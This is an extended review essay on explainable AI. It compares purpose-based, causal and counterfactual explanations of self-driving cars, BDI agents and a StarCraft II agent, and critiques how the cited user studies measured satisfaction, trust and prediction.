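Perceived purpose's lead as a predictor of satisfaction is less impressive than it sounds. On its own, it correlated with satisfaction at 0.31, about the same as mentions of road layout or traffic laws, at 0.32. The questionnaire also split mechanistic content over two scales but kept purpose on one, which gave purpose an advantage when single predictors were compared. The purpose and satisfaction ratings came from the same person, so one general impression may have influenced both. The researchers controlled only the prompts, and asking for a purpose produced explanations no better than asking for a cause.

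One reason for the tie may be that people rarely separate causes from purposes. Raters judged that 73 per cent of the explanations contained at least two kinds of content. A writer might say that the car slowed after noticing the crossing, which is a cause, and stopped to let people cross, which is a purpose. Even when writers were asked only to describe the car's actions, 38 per cent of their answers contained phrases that Gyevnar and colleagues counted as purposive. But the most common by far was "wait to", and saying that a car "waited for the pedestrians to cross" may just mean that it stood still until they had crossed.

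### The intentional stance

Gyevnar and colleagues interpret their results using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting and explaining something's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. In their example, a person goes to the fridge because they want a beer and believe there is one inside. People can understand this explanation, or predict where the person will go next, without knowing anything about the person's nerves or muscles.

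Explanations that cite a purpose also remain correct when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed, but a list of their usual turns would be wrong.

People can take the intentional stance toward a thing without believing that it has a mind. They say that a car doesn't want to start, or that a laptop won't talk to the printer, because this is a convenient way to describe a complicated machine. If they treat a self-driving car the same way, they should like explanations that give the purpose of its actions, and it should matter little whether a person or a computer is driving.

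They should also find the usual kind of counterfactual disappointing. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" identifies the cause of the stop but gives no purpose. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" suggests one by describing what the car avoided. The counterfactual prompt called for a different scene rather than a different action by the car, so it steered writers away from the second kind, which fits the intentional stance.

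The published examples don't support the idea that counterfactuals about the action would have done better. For the crossing scene, a counterfactual that removed the pedestrians scored 4.33, while two that imagined the car driving on and perhaps causing an accident scored 3.00 and 2.13. Three examples are far too few to settle the question, but they show that some writers changed the action even though the prompt told them to change the scene.

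The comparison of human and computer drivers has a more serious weakness, because only the writers' instructions varied. Some writers explained the behaviour of a "self-driving car" and others that of a "car", which they were left to assume had a human driver. The questions about quality referred to a "self-driving car" for every rater. The two sets of explanations received similar ratings for quality and for perceived purpose. Both Bayes factors were 0.02, so the ratings were about 50 times more likely under a model with no difference. The result shows that people write about a self-driving car's purposes as readily as about an ordinary car's, but not whether raters would be equally satisfied by the same explanation of a human driver and of a machine.

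In an experiment reported in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, participants saw pictures of cars either with or without a driver. They rated how intentional the car's behaviour was and how plausible they found different types of causal explanation. Their answers were similar for both kinds of car, but they agreed with one another considerably less about the driverless ones.

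When a machine has a learned policy, explaining its behaviour by purpose can satisfy people and fit everything the machine has done so far, yet give them a false expectation of what it will do next. Suppose someone says the parcel robot took its route to reach the laboratory. This implies that the robot would look for another way if the long corridor were closed. An agent programmed with explicit goals might do so, but a robot that had learned its policy only with the corridor open might stand at the barrier.

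### Counterfactuals about a blood-alcohol app

Before the driving study, Celar and Byrne (2023) had found in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* that people preferred counterfactuals. They told participants about a phone app called SafeLimit, which decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving based on their weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach was full.

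In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation. Some read counterfactual explanations, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. Others read the matching causal explanations, such as that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units. Other groups read the same cases recast as decisions by an app called ChemSafe about whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle.

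People who read counterfactuals rated their explanations as more helpful than people who read causal explanations did. A satisfaction questionnaire at the end gave broadly similar results. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases, and the people who had read counterfactuals did no better. Users were right 66 per cent of the time for alcohol and 56 per cent for chemicals, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The experiment that tested predictions of a correct app found that counterfactuals did not improve prediction, although Gyevnar and colleagues cite this work as an example of them doing so.

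Counterfactuals did have an advantage in a second experiment, in which 173 new participants imagined that the facts in each case were about themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals made choices that matched the app's decisions more often. But counterfactuals led to better choices in only eight of the 16 cases. Causal explanations did so in six, and there was little difference in the other two.

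Counterfactuals worked better when the right answer was that the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, and causal explanations worked better when the person was over the limit or the chemical was unsafe. Celar and Byrne point out that the more useful explanation in each case mentioned the bad outcome. Being over the limit is mentioned in the counterfactual about Elliot, who is under it, and in the causal explanation about Jarred, who is over it. Perhaps the mention of danger helped people more than the counterfactual wording did.

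### Why the two studies disagree

Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises from differences between the systems. SafeLimit applies a formula to five inputs, and its purpose is clear. Users mainly want to know which inputs would put someone over the limit, and a counterfactual gives them that information. A car moving through traffic looks much more like an agent, so people ask about its purpose.

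This is plausible, but the two studies also used different methods. Celar and Byrne kept the content of each explanation the same and changed only the phrasing. The people who wrote about the cars chose their own content, and people choose different content for causes than for counterfactuals. In earlier research that Celar and Byrne describe, people tended to blame a drunk driver when asked for the cause of a crash, but to imagine the main character driving home by another route when asked how it could have been avoided. Raters who disliked the counterfactuals about the cars may therefore have disliked their content rather than their form.

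The writers' task also varied, as they had to explain in response to two of the prompts but describe changes in response to the counterfactual one. Some writers struggled to think of any change for certain scenes, such as one where the car slows for a sharp bend. The counterfactual prompt produced about 21 usable answers per scene, compared with 24 or 25 for the other two. Raters then judged every answer as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did, although writers had not been asked for one in the counterfactual prompt.

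The teleological prompt, on the other hand, was a contrastive question about why the car took these actions "over different actions", with the other actions as the foil. The low ratings for counterfactuals are therefore not evidence that people dislike contrastive explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues blur the difference by using "contrastive" as a simpler word for "counterfactual" in their instructions to raters.

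Participants also had different reasons for reading the explanations. The app's users knew from a practice round that they would soon have to predict its decisions or make their own, so it helped them to know what would change a decision. The people who rated the car's explanations had no such task to prepare for, and the studies by Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that this difference affects ratings.

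A fairer test, which neither study ran, would take one fact about a single drive, such as the pedestrians on the crossing, and phrase it as a cause, a purpose, a change to the scene and a change to the car's action. Researchers would then ask people to predict what the car would do.

### Explanations with no driving system behind them

In the first study, the researchers animated the self-driving car's movements themselves, and the writers worked out a sensible reason for those movements from what they saw. No decision process produced the movements, so the explanations could not be faithful or unfaithful to one. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that people might prefer other explanations if they knew more about the AI model driving the car.

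The writers also knew the car's destination, but the raters did not. An explanation that revealed the destination therefore told raters something new, which could have made explanations by purpose more satisfying. A passenger in a self-driving car usually knows where it is going and might gain less from being told.

The study did not measure user accuracy either, so it is unknown whether the explanations people liked would help them predict what the car does next. This is worth checking because the more popular explanations of the alcohol app did not improve predictions. Gyevnar and colleagues have published the explanations and ratings as a dataset called Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD), so other researchers could test whether the explanations help new participants predict the car's behaviour.

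### Wrong explanations of good driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a car's explanation is visibly wrong. They used a driving simulator to make realistic videos, seen from inside the car, in which a message appeared on the dashboard and a computer voice read it aloud. Each of 232 people watched nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the message.

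In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian. The accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. The third version, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road," also gave the wrong action. After each video, participants rated the explanation and the car, and chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves.

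| | Accurate message | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Satisfaction fell, as one would expect, but Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell too, since the driving was always lawful and never changed. Confidence was about 0.45 points lower when the message described an action that would have caused a crash than when it made a harmless mistake about the action.

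Participants may have been reasonable. A car that confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist may have a perception fault that could later cause an accident. The message is evidence about the driving if both depend on the same information, but in this experiment they did not, because the researchers had written the messages separately. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators to reassure passengers about the driving when only the explanations are faulty, but warn that these could mislead people if the driving and explanation systems are connected.

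The study's design probably made the effect larger than it would be on an ordinary journey. Participants saw each scene three times with different messages, which drew attention to the messages. Afterwards they rated the accuracy of explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability. Kaufman and colleagues think this may be partly because the experiment made accuracy prominent. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars hardly changed, although they felt they understood such cars' decisions less well than before.

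The mistakes were also easy to notice, since anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Celar and Byrne tested less obvious mistakes by reversing every decision their two apps made. People then found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, the opposite of the result with correct decisions. They knew enough about drinking to notice the mistakes, but not enough about the chemicals. A wrong explanation lowers people's opinion of a system only if they can tell that it is wrong, and they often can't when the explanation concerns the inside of a neural network.

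### Tying the words to the driving decision

A system from the self-driving car company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) connects its explanations to the decisions themselves. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reported that the journal *Nature* published the work in September 2026. The earlier *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works and how the team tested it on a real car.

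The car's original planner is a neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving. Its training method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, works out a reward from examples of good behaviour instead of using one that a designer has written. At each moment the planner considers 146 possible paths for the next few seconds. It combines the scene and each path i into a list of numbers, zᵢ, and a final layer R turns this list into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving:

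rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

The car follows the path with the highest score. Nothing in zᵢ has a name that a driver would understand.

The new system, called a concept-wrapper network or CW-Net, replaces that final layer with two steps:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), then r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The first step, C, estimates how well the situation fits eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second step, R′, scores the path using only those estimates. A screen in the car shows the estimates for the chosen path as percentages. These percentages come from the numbers used to score the path, whereas a language model that comments on the driving afterwards could give a reason that played no part in the decision.

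The team built CW-Net by freezing the rest of the network and training only the two new steps, C and R′. C learned from driving records with concept labels, and R′ learned to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, the driving measures changed by less than 1 per cent.

The connection guarantees that the numbers matter to the decision, but not that their names are accurate. When the network detected a concept in data kept back from training, the concept was present 23 per cent of the time on average, a measure known as *precision*. For "close to another vehicle", precision was 10 per cent. Eight or ten numbers were also enough to choose among 146 paths almost as the original planner did, which suggests that they carry more information than their names convey. Kenny and colleagues accept that the experimental planner did not separate all the concepts well, but argue that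 knowing this is useful because it points to likely faults in the driving.

### Three surprises on a test track

The team tested the car on closed roads with an experienced safety driver and described three situations in which the display corrected the driver's mental model.

In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high percentage for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the percentage fell and the car set off again. This test used a simpler version of the system, in which the concept estimates ran alongside the original planner without affecting it. Kenny and colleagues note that such explanations may be less faithful.

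In another case, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a peak for "approaching stopped vehicle" shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The team ran a counterfactual test of the driver's explanation on the real road by removing the cone. The car stopped in the same place with a similar peak, so the cone was not the reason.

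The third situation involved a cyclist. The car always stopped safely, but the percentage for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1. As the driver noticed this over several runs, they became more cautious and switched on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the caution was justified, because the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have caused a collision. A separate set of safety rules had stopped the car each time.

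An explanation by purpose would have done harm here by hiding the fault in the planner. "The car stopped to protect the cyclist" fits everything visible from the driver's seat, and it is the kind of explanation that scored 4.80 in the crossing scene. The display showed only a percentage close to zero, with no purpose, and that was enough to make the driver more careful.

These three episodes don't measure how often drivers predict the car correctly. To get statistical evidence, Kenny and colleagues showed 120 people online videos of the same situations. Half saw the system's explanation. The other half read only that the car had learned to drive from expert human demonstrations, which is true but doesn't explain the particular stop. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken view. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the system's explanation and 5.46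 without it, a very large difference.

The question measured whether people gave up a wrong idea, not whether they could predict what the car would do. Kenny and colleagues chose not to ask about the correct idea because the explanation practically stated it, so people might just have repeated it.

A fourth video, which the team left out of the results, shows a problem with this measure. The car again braked for no visible reason while the display indicated a stopped vehicle. Further analysis traced the braking to a failure in the part of the planner that proposes possible paths, which the concepts do not cover. Although the display gave the wrong cause, it shifted people's ratings significantly, as the other three explanations had.

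## A coffee-fetching agent with explicit goals and beliefs

CW-Net's designers had to attach names to numbers that a neural network had already learned. In an older kind of program, programmers start by writing down named goals, plans for reaching them and conditions for using each plan. The program checks these to choose its actions, and an explanation can draw on the same goals and conditions.

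### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Researchers call these programs *BDI agents*, after the beliefs, desires and intentions they store. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the outcomes it aims for, and intentions are the ones it has decided to pursue. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a cycle in which the agent reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, generates desires that fit them, discards the ones it can't currently achieve and acts on the rest. A program can do all this without a mind, since "believing" that Ann is in her office only means storing that statement as true.

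Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, show how such an agent can explain itself. Their example is Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and wants coffee. He has three ways of getting it:

| Source | Condition | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen machine | A staff card is available | Bad | Free |
| Pod machine in Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | Free |
| Coffee shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

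Jo cares most about getting real coffee, which the kitchen machine doesn't make. After that he cares about saving money, and then about distance.

The program stores all this as a *goal tree*. "Get coffee" is at the top, with a branch below it for each source, and the agent has to complete only one branch. Each branch is a sequence of steps, such as going to the shop, paying and collecting the coffee. The kitchen branch begins with a choice between Jo's staff card and a colleague's.

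Suppose Ann is out, a staff card is available and Jo has money. With Ann out, Jo can't get coffee from her office, which leaves the kitchen and the shop. Jo chooses the shop because Jo ranks real coffee above saving money. If Ann had been in, Jo would have chosen her office based on the same ranking, because the coffee there is both real and free.

### Reading the explanation off the tree

Someone now asks why Jo paid at the shop. The program has a record of the actions carried out so far, called a *trace*, and it assembles the answer from the trace and the tree:

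1. It checks that the action is in the trace. If Jo never paid, the question has no answer.
2. It collects the conditions that made the action possible. Jo had money.
3. At each choice of branch that led to the action, it records the condition that opened the chosen branch (Jo had money), the false conditions that closed other branches (Ann was out) and a preference over any branch that was still open (shop coffee over kitchen coffee).
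4. It adds the goals above the action. Jo wanted coffee from the shop. The program leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee, which is less informative.
5. It adds *links*, which are cases where one action prepares for another. Jo had to pay in order to get the coffee.

Plans can also fail. If Jo walks to Ann's office and finds that Ann has just left for a meeting, the agent goes back up the tree and tries another branch. The explanation for going to the shop then includes the failed attempt to get coffee from Ann.

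### How people explain what they do on purpose

Winikoff and colleagues took these ingredients from Bertram Malle's research on everyday explanations. In Malle's account, people give plain causes for unintentional behaviour but usually explain intentional actions with *reasons*, which are the beliefs, desires and *valuings* that led the person to form the intention. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking good coffee. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) reports that people give reasons in about 80 per cent of their explanations of intentional actions.

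Reasons describe the situation as the person saw it. "She thought she was late for her class" explains why a student rushed off, even if she was early. Reasons also have to make the action sensible, and her belief that she was late wouldn't do that if she didn't care about being on time. People often mention only one reason because listeners can infer the others.

Malle separates reasons from two other explanations of intentional actions. "Anne invited Ben for dinner because she is friendly" gives the *causal history* of Anne's reasons. Her friendliness led to those reasons, whatever they were, but she need not have thought about it. "She hit her free throws because she had practiced" gives an *enabling factor*, which explains how she succeeded but not why she tried.

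In 2017 Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that autonomous systems should explain their actions the way people explain theirs. Thellman and de Graaf restate the argument in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. People interpret robots with the concepts they use for one another, so they will look for beliefs and desires in a robot's explanation. A printout of the algorithm may suit an engineer checking the software, but it does not answer an ordinary user's question.

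Good evidence supports the first step. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the human-like explanations people expected from robots mostly cited perception, desire and thinking, and very few cited feelings. Only two of the explanations explicitly mentioned an alternative action. This is compatible with Miller's view that why-questions are contrastive, since Miller allows the contrast to go unstated.

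The second step is weaker, because familiar words can suggest abilities that the robot lacks. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video of a person moving a ball from under one cup to another while a robot called Pepper was looking away. Nineteen per cent of the viewers attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Robots arguably have no beliefs about what people are thinking, and Thellman and de Graaf doubt that systems built with reinforcement learning could correct this kind of misunderstanding.

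### Which reasons people preferred

Winikoff and colleagues tested their explanations on 109 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person read the coffee story, learned which source Jo had used and ranked five explanations. For coffee from Ann's office, the five were roughly:

- **Valuing and belief:** this is the best coffee available, and I had no money.
- **Vague valuing:** this is the best coffee available.
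- **Specific valuing:** this coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's.
- **Beliefs:** I had no money, and Ann was in.
- **Goal and belief:** I wanted coffee, and Ann was in.

People preferred the first and third explanations to the other three. In two of the three groups they also preferred the first to the third, so a valuing alone was not enough. People generally liked the vague valuing least, except those who read that Jo had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best.

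*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a different story, in which a phone assistant called SAM buys its user a bus ticket home, although the user normally walks or cycles. Participants again ranked five explanations, which combined beliefs (no bicycle was available, but money was), a valuing (the bus is quickest, which SAM assumes matters most to the user), a desire (to let the user catch the bus) and a link (the user needs a ticket to travel).

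People ranked the explanation with beliefs and a valuing highest, followed by the valuing alone and the explanation with all four elements. They ranked beliefs alone, and beliefs with a desire, lowest. In a statistical model of the rankings, the odds that people would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high if it included a valuing. The odds were 2.3 times as high with beliefs, 1.7 times as high with a desire, and 69 per cent lower with a link.

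The figures for links and desires are less reliable than the one for valuings. Only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. The two explanations that differed only in whether they included a desire did not differ significantly in rank.

Valuings may have done so well because they answered the question people had in mind. SAM's beliefs explain why the user couldn't cycle and could take the bus. But walking home needs neither a bicycle nor money, so only the valuing explains why SAM didn't leave the user to walk. In the coffee story, too, a valuing explains why the agent chose one source over any other available.

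Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, compared goals with beliefs and left out valuings. In 2023 they asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. For example, the robot prepared a meal because "It was close to a usual mealtime." Each person saw seven explanations of each type and rated their usefulness from 1 to 7, so totals for each type could range from 7 to 49.

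| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 |
| Belief | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| The action restated | 20 |

Ratings for beliefs and goals did not differ significantly, and 64 per cent of participants gave the combination their highest total or tied it for highest. Participants gave low ratings to explanations that only restated the action, whereas people at the photocopier had accepted an empty reason as if it were a real one. But participants with a more positive attitude to the robot found every type of explanation more useful, including restated actions, so each rating probably partly reflects what they thought of the robot.

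### Shortening the answer with a contrast

Full explanations get longer as the tree grows. In February 2026, Winikoff extended the method to contrastive questions that name the alternative action (the foil).

Suppose the agent gets its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and makes coffee there. Ann is out, the agent has money and a colleague's card is also available. In this version the agent prefers the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why it got its own card, the full answer has six parts:

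- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program finds where the two actions separate in the tree, at the choice of card. It drops the reasons for choices higher up, such as kitchen over shop, because they apply equally to both cards. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the questioner found nothing odd about those actions. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

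When the questioner doesn't name a foil, the program checks every action that could have started an alternative branch and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. In this example, it restores all six reasons because the agent could have begun by walking to the shop, so the program needs the foil to give the short answer.

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive one stayed roughly the same length, no matter how long the full one was. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari produce contrastive answers for agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language, using the agent's plans and a record of what it executed.

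### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff then tested whether people benefited from the shorter answers. Winikoff collected 161 responses through Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and excluded people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104.

Every participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and the third saw none. In one scenario, the robot mixed ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

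| Median trust (1 to 5) | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = .009 for the robot and .042 for the drone). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. One passage of the paper swaps the robot's and drone's medians for full explanations, but full explanations have the lowest median for both systems either way.

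Satisfaction did not show the same pattern as trust. Ratings of the two kinds of explanation on a quality questionnaire from Hoffman and colleagues did not differ significantly in any scenario, and people were no more likely to find the level of detail about right when the explanation was contrastive. They rated their own understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios (p = .041), which could easily be chance given six tests.

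At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations directly. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

People preferred the full explanation in two scenarios, perhaps because the contrastive one left out a reason they wanted to know. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." Winikoff suggests that people who had not thought of tossing it wanted the other reason, that the first side was ready. In the other scenario, the drone has a low battery and heads for a charging station. The foil was charging at once, so the contrastive explanation mentioned only that the drone was not yet at the station. It left out the low battery, which is probably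 what most people would want to know.

In those same two scenarios, people who saw the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw no explanation (p = .010 and .012). So the version people preferred when comparing the two lowered their confidence when they saw it alone. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence, and cites an earlier health app for children with diabetes whose users were less likely to follow its recommendations when it explained them.

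Length may not be the only cause. In the last two drone scenarios, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanations refer to "a task to guide the first responder". This apparent mistake in the materials could have lowered trust in the drone among people who read them.

The systems behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so greater trust was appropriate. The study could not show whether contrastive explanations would also help people notice a bad decision. It also did not measure how accurately people understood the systems, since they only rated their own understanding.

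### When the stated reason is the reason used

The strongest argument for a BDI agent's explanations is that they are faithful. The program requires the agent to check the condition "Ann is in her office" before using the office branch, so an explanation that cites Ann's absence names something that affected the choice. If a programmer changed that stored belief but not Jo's ranking, the agent would go to Ann's office instead.

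This guarantee does not cover the whole explanation. Winikoff's 2026 method infers some preferences by treating any available branch that the agent did not take as less valued. If a program took the first available plan on its list, the stated preference would be false. The original coffee example is safer because its programmers also recorded the quality, cost and distance of each source. The guarantee is similarly limited for beliefs. If a neural network uses a camera image to determine whether Ann is in, the explanation can correctly report the belief without showing what in the image produced it. As the drone scenarios show, the final English text can also contain a wrong reason even when software selects the reasons from a tree.

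An agent trained by reinforcement learning to fetch coffee might make the same trips as one with explicit goals and beliefs. "I went to the shop because Ann was out" would fit all of them, but the network has no stored statement about Ann to look up. The agent might instead be responding to the light in her office, which is usually off when she is away. To find out, someone would have to leave the light on while Ann is out and see where the agent goes.

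Winikoff suggests extending the method to agents of this kind by modelling their observed behaviour and ascribing beliefs and intentions to them. This would mean taking the intentional stance, and each ascribed belief would need a test like the one with the light. The agent's training record could directly support the mechanistic explanation that earlier trips to the office earned no reward when Ann was out. Malle would class this explanation as causal history rather than a reason.

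## StarCraft II: explaining an action by its chain of effects

Unlike a goal tree, a learned policy stores no conditions that could be used to explain an action. Madumal and colleagues therefore explain an action by its consequences, without looking inside the policy. Their *action influence model* traces how the action changes the game and how those changes eventually lead to reward.

The main example is StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy one another's bases. The agent plays a simplified version with four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train a soldier and attack. Barracks produce soldiers, and supply depots raise the number of soldiers a player may have. A depot does no damage, so a spectator could reasonably ask why the agent builds one.

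### A graph with actions on its arrows

A *structural causal model* is a standard way to represent causes and effects using variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable that computes its value from its causes. Madumal and colleagues use nine variables for StarCraft. Four are the numbers of workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B) and the agent's own soldiers (A). Three record the soldiers' health, their location and the enemy's location. The other two count the enemy units and buildings that the agent destroys to earn its reward.

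In an action influence model, every arrow also carries an action. Depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains one, so the arrows from S and B to A carry the label "train". A variable has a separate equation for each action that changes it, for example:

S = F₁(W), when the agent builds a depot

A = F₂(S, B), when the agent trains a soldier

The method has four steps:

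1. A designer draws the graph by hand, deciding which variables affect which others and through which action.
2. While the agent trains, a program stores each step it takes: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. The program draws random samples from this store and fits the equations to them. A step in which the agent built a depot adjusts only the equation for depots.
4. To explain an action, the program fills in the current value of every variable and follows the arrows from the action until it reaches a reward.

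The agent uses none of this when it plays. It is *model-free*, meaning it learns which actions lead to good results without learning a model of how the game works.

### Complete, minimal and contrastive answers

A *complete explanation* lists every variable on the path from the action to the reward. For building a depot, the path runs from depots to soldiers to destroyed enemy units and buildings.

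Long paths would overwhelm people, so Madumal and colleagues define a *minimally complete explanation*, which keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variable just before the reward, and the reward itself. The depot path has no other variables, so its complete and minimal explanations are the same. Suppose instead that the parcel robot presses a button to call the lift, rides it upstairs, reaches the laboratory and delivers the parcel. The minimal explanation keeps the lift, the laboratory and the delivery, but drops the trip upstairs.

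This rule selects links only by their position, so it would drop the trip upstairs even if that were the one thing the listener didn't know. Madumal and colleagues accept that other rules are possible, including ones based on what the listener knows, but chose to assume nothing about the listener.

To answer a "why not?" question, the program compares a minimal explanation of the action the agent took in the actual state with a minimal explanation of the action the user had in mind, in an imagined state where that action would have been the best choice. The *minimally complete contrastive explanation* gives only the differences between the two, along with the reward the actual action leads to.

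In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The imagined state is identical except that it has 3 depots. This difference suggests that barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had already had enough depots.

The user never sees those numbers. A template turns the result into a sentence saying that building a depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The user learns little about depots beyond what their name conveys, and the sentence doesn't mention barracks. It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. Under the paper's definition, the program should simulate the effects of building barracks, which are the numbers of barracks, soldiers and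 enemy losses. But in the example these all keep their old values, and only the number of depots changes.

### Predictions by the program and by people

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. The program uses each equation to predict the next value of its variable, finds the variable that would change most from its current value, and selects the action that belongs to that variable's equation. They assumed that a well-trained agent will do whatever has the biggest effect.

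This rule correctly predicted 94.7 per cent of the StarCraft agent's actions. In five other standard test problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the best results ranged from 56.9 to 86.0 per cent. The lowest figure was for a two-legged walking robot, whose actions vary continuously. The method cannot handle such actions accurately.

For the human study, the team recruited 120 people through Mechanical Turk and put 30 in each of four groups. Everyone watched clips from a 22-minute match between the agent and the game's built-in opponent. One group saw no explanations. The others could ask "why?" or "why not?" about an action and received one of three kinds of answer:

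- **Chain of effects:** the text described above, with the relevant part of the graph.
- **Detailed chain:** the same, with smaller component actions added to the graph.
- **Relevant variable:** a statement from an older method that an action is likely to increase a particular variable.

Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Four clips fitted a chain from the training clips, and the other four required participants to combine several chains. The last column below comes from a second analysis that gave no points for "I don't know".

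| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of effects | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed chain | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

People who saw the chain of effects did significantly better than those who saw relevant variables (p = .034) or no explanation (p = .006). They scored 2.4 points higher than the group with no explanation, or a little more than one extra correct prediction in eight. No other pair of groups differed significantly.

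Satisfaction followed a different pattern. After each of the five training clips, participants rated the explanation on items from Hoffman and colleagues' scale. Chain-of-effects explanations scored significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations on completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Compared with no explanation, they scored significantly higher only on sufficient detail (p = .039). Relevant-variable explanations had slightly lower average ratings than no explanation, so a poor explanation may satisfy people no more than having none.

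Readers who were given the chain of effects predicted the agent better than both other groups, but they did not rate their understanding of it significantly higher than either group did. We would expect an explanation that merely pleases to do the opposite, making readers feel they understand the agent without helping them predict it.

Trust did not differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

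### The game or the policy

On average, participants rated their experience with StarCraft II at 2 out of 5. They could have learned from the graph that depots allow more soldiers and that soldiers destroy enemy buildings, which would help them predict what any competent player would do. Their higher scores therefore don't show that they learned much about this agent.

Another agent could build a depot every two minutes, whatever the size of its army. If someone asked why, the program would follow the same arrows and give the same reason, that depots lead to more soldiers and more enemy losses. The fitted equations might differ slightly, because this agent would meet different situations, but the chain would still come from the designer. The explanation correctly describes what depots are for in the game, but it leaves out the clock that triggers the action.

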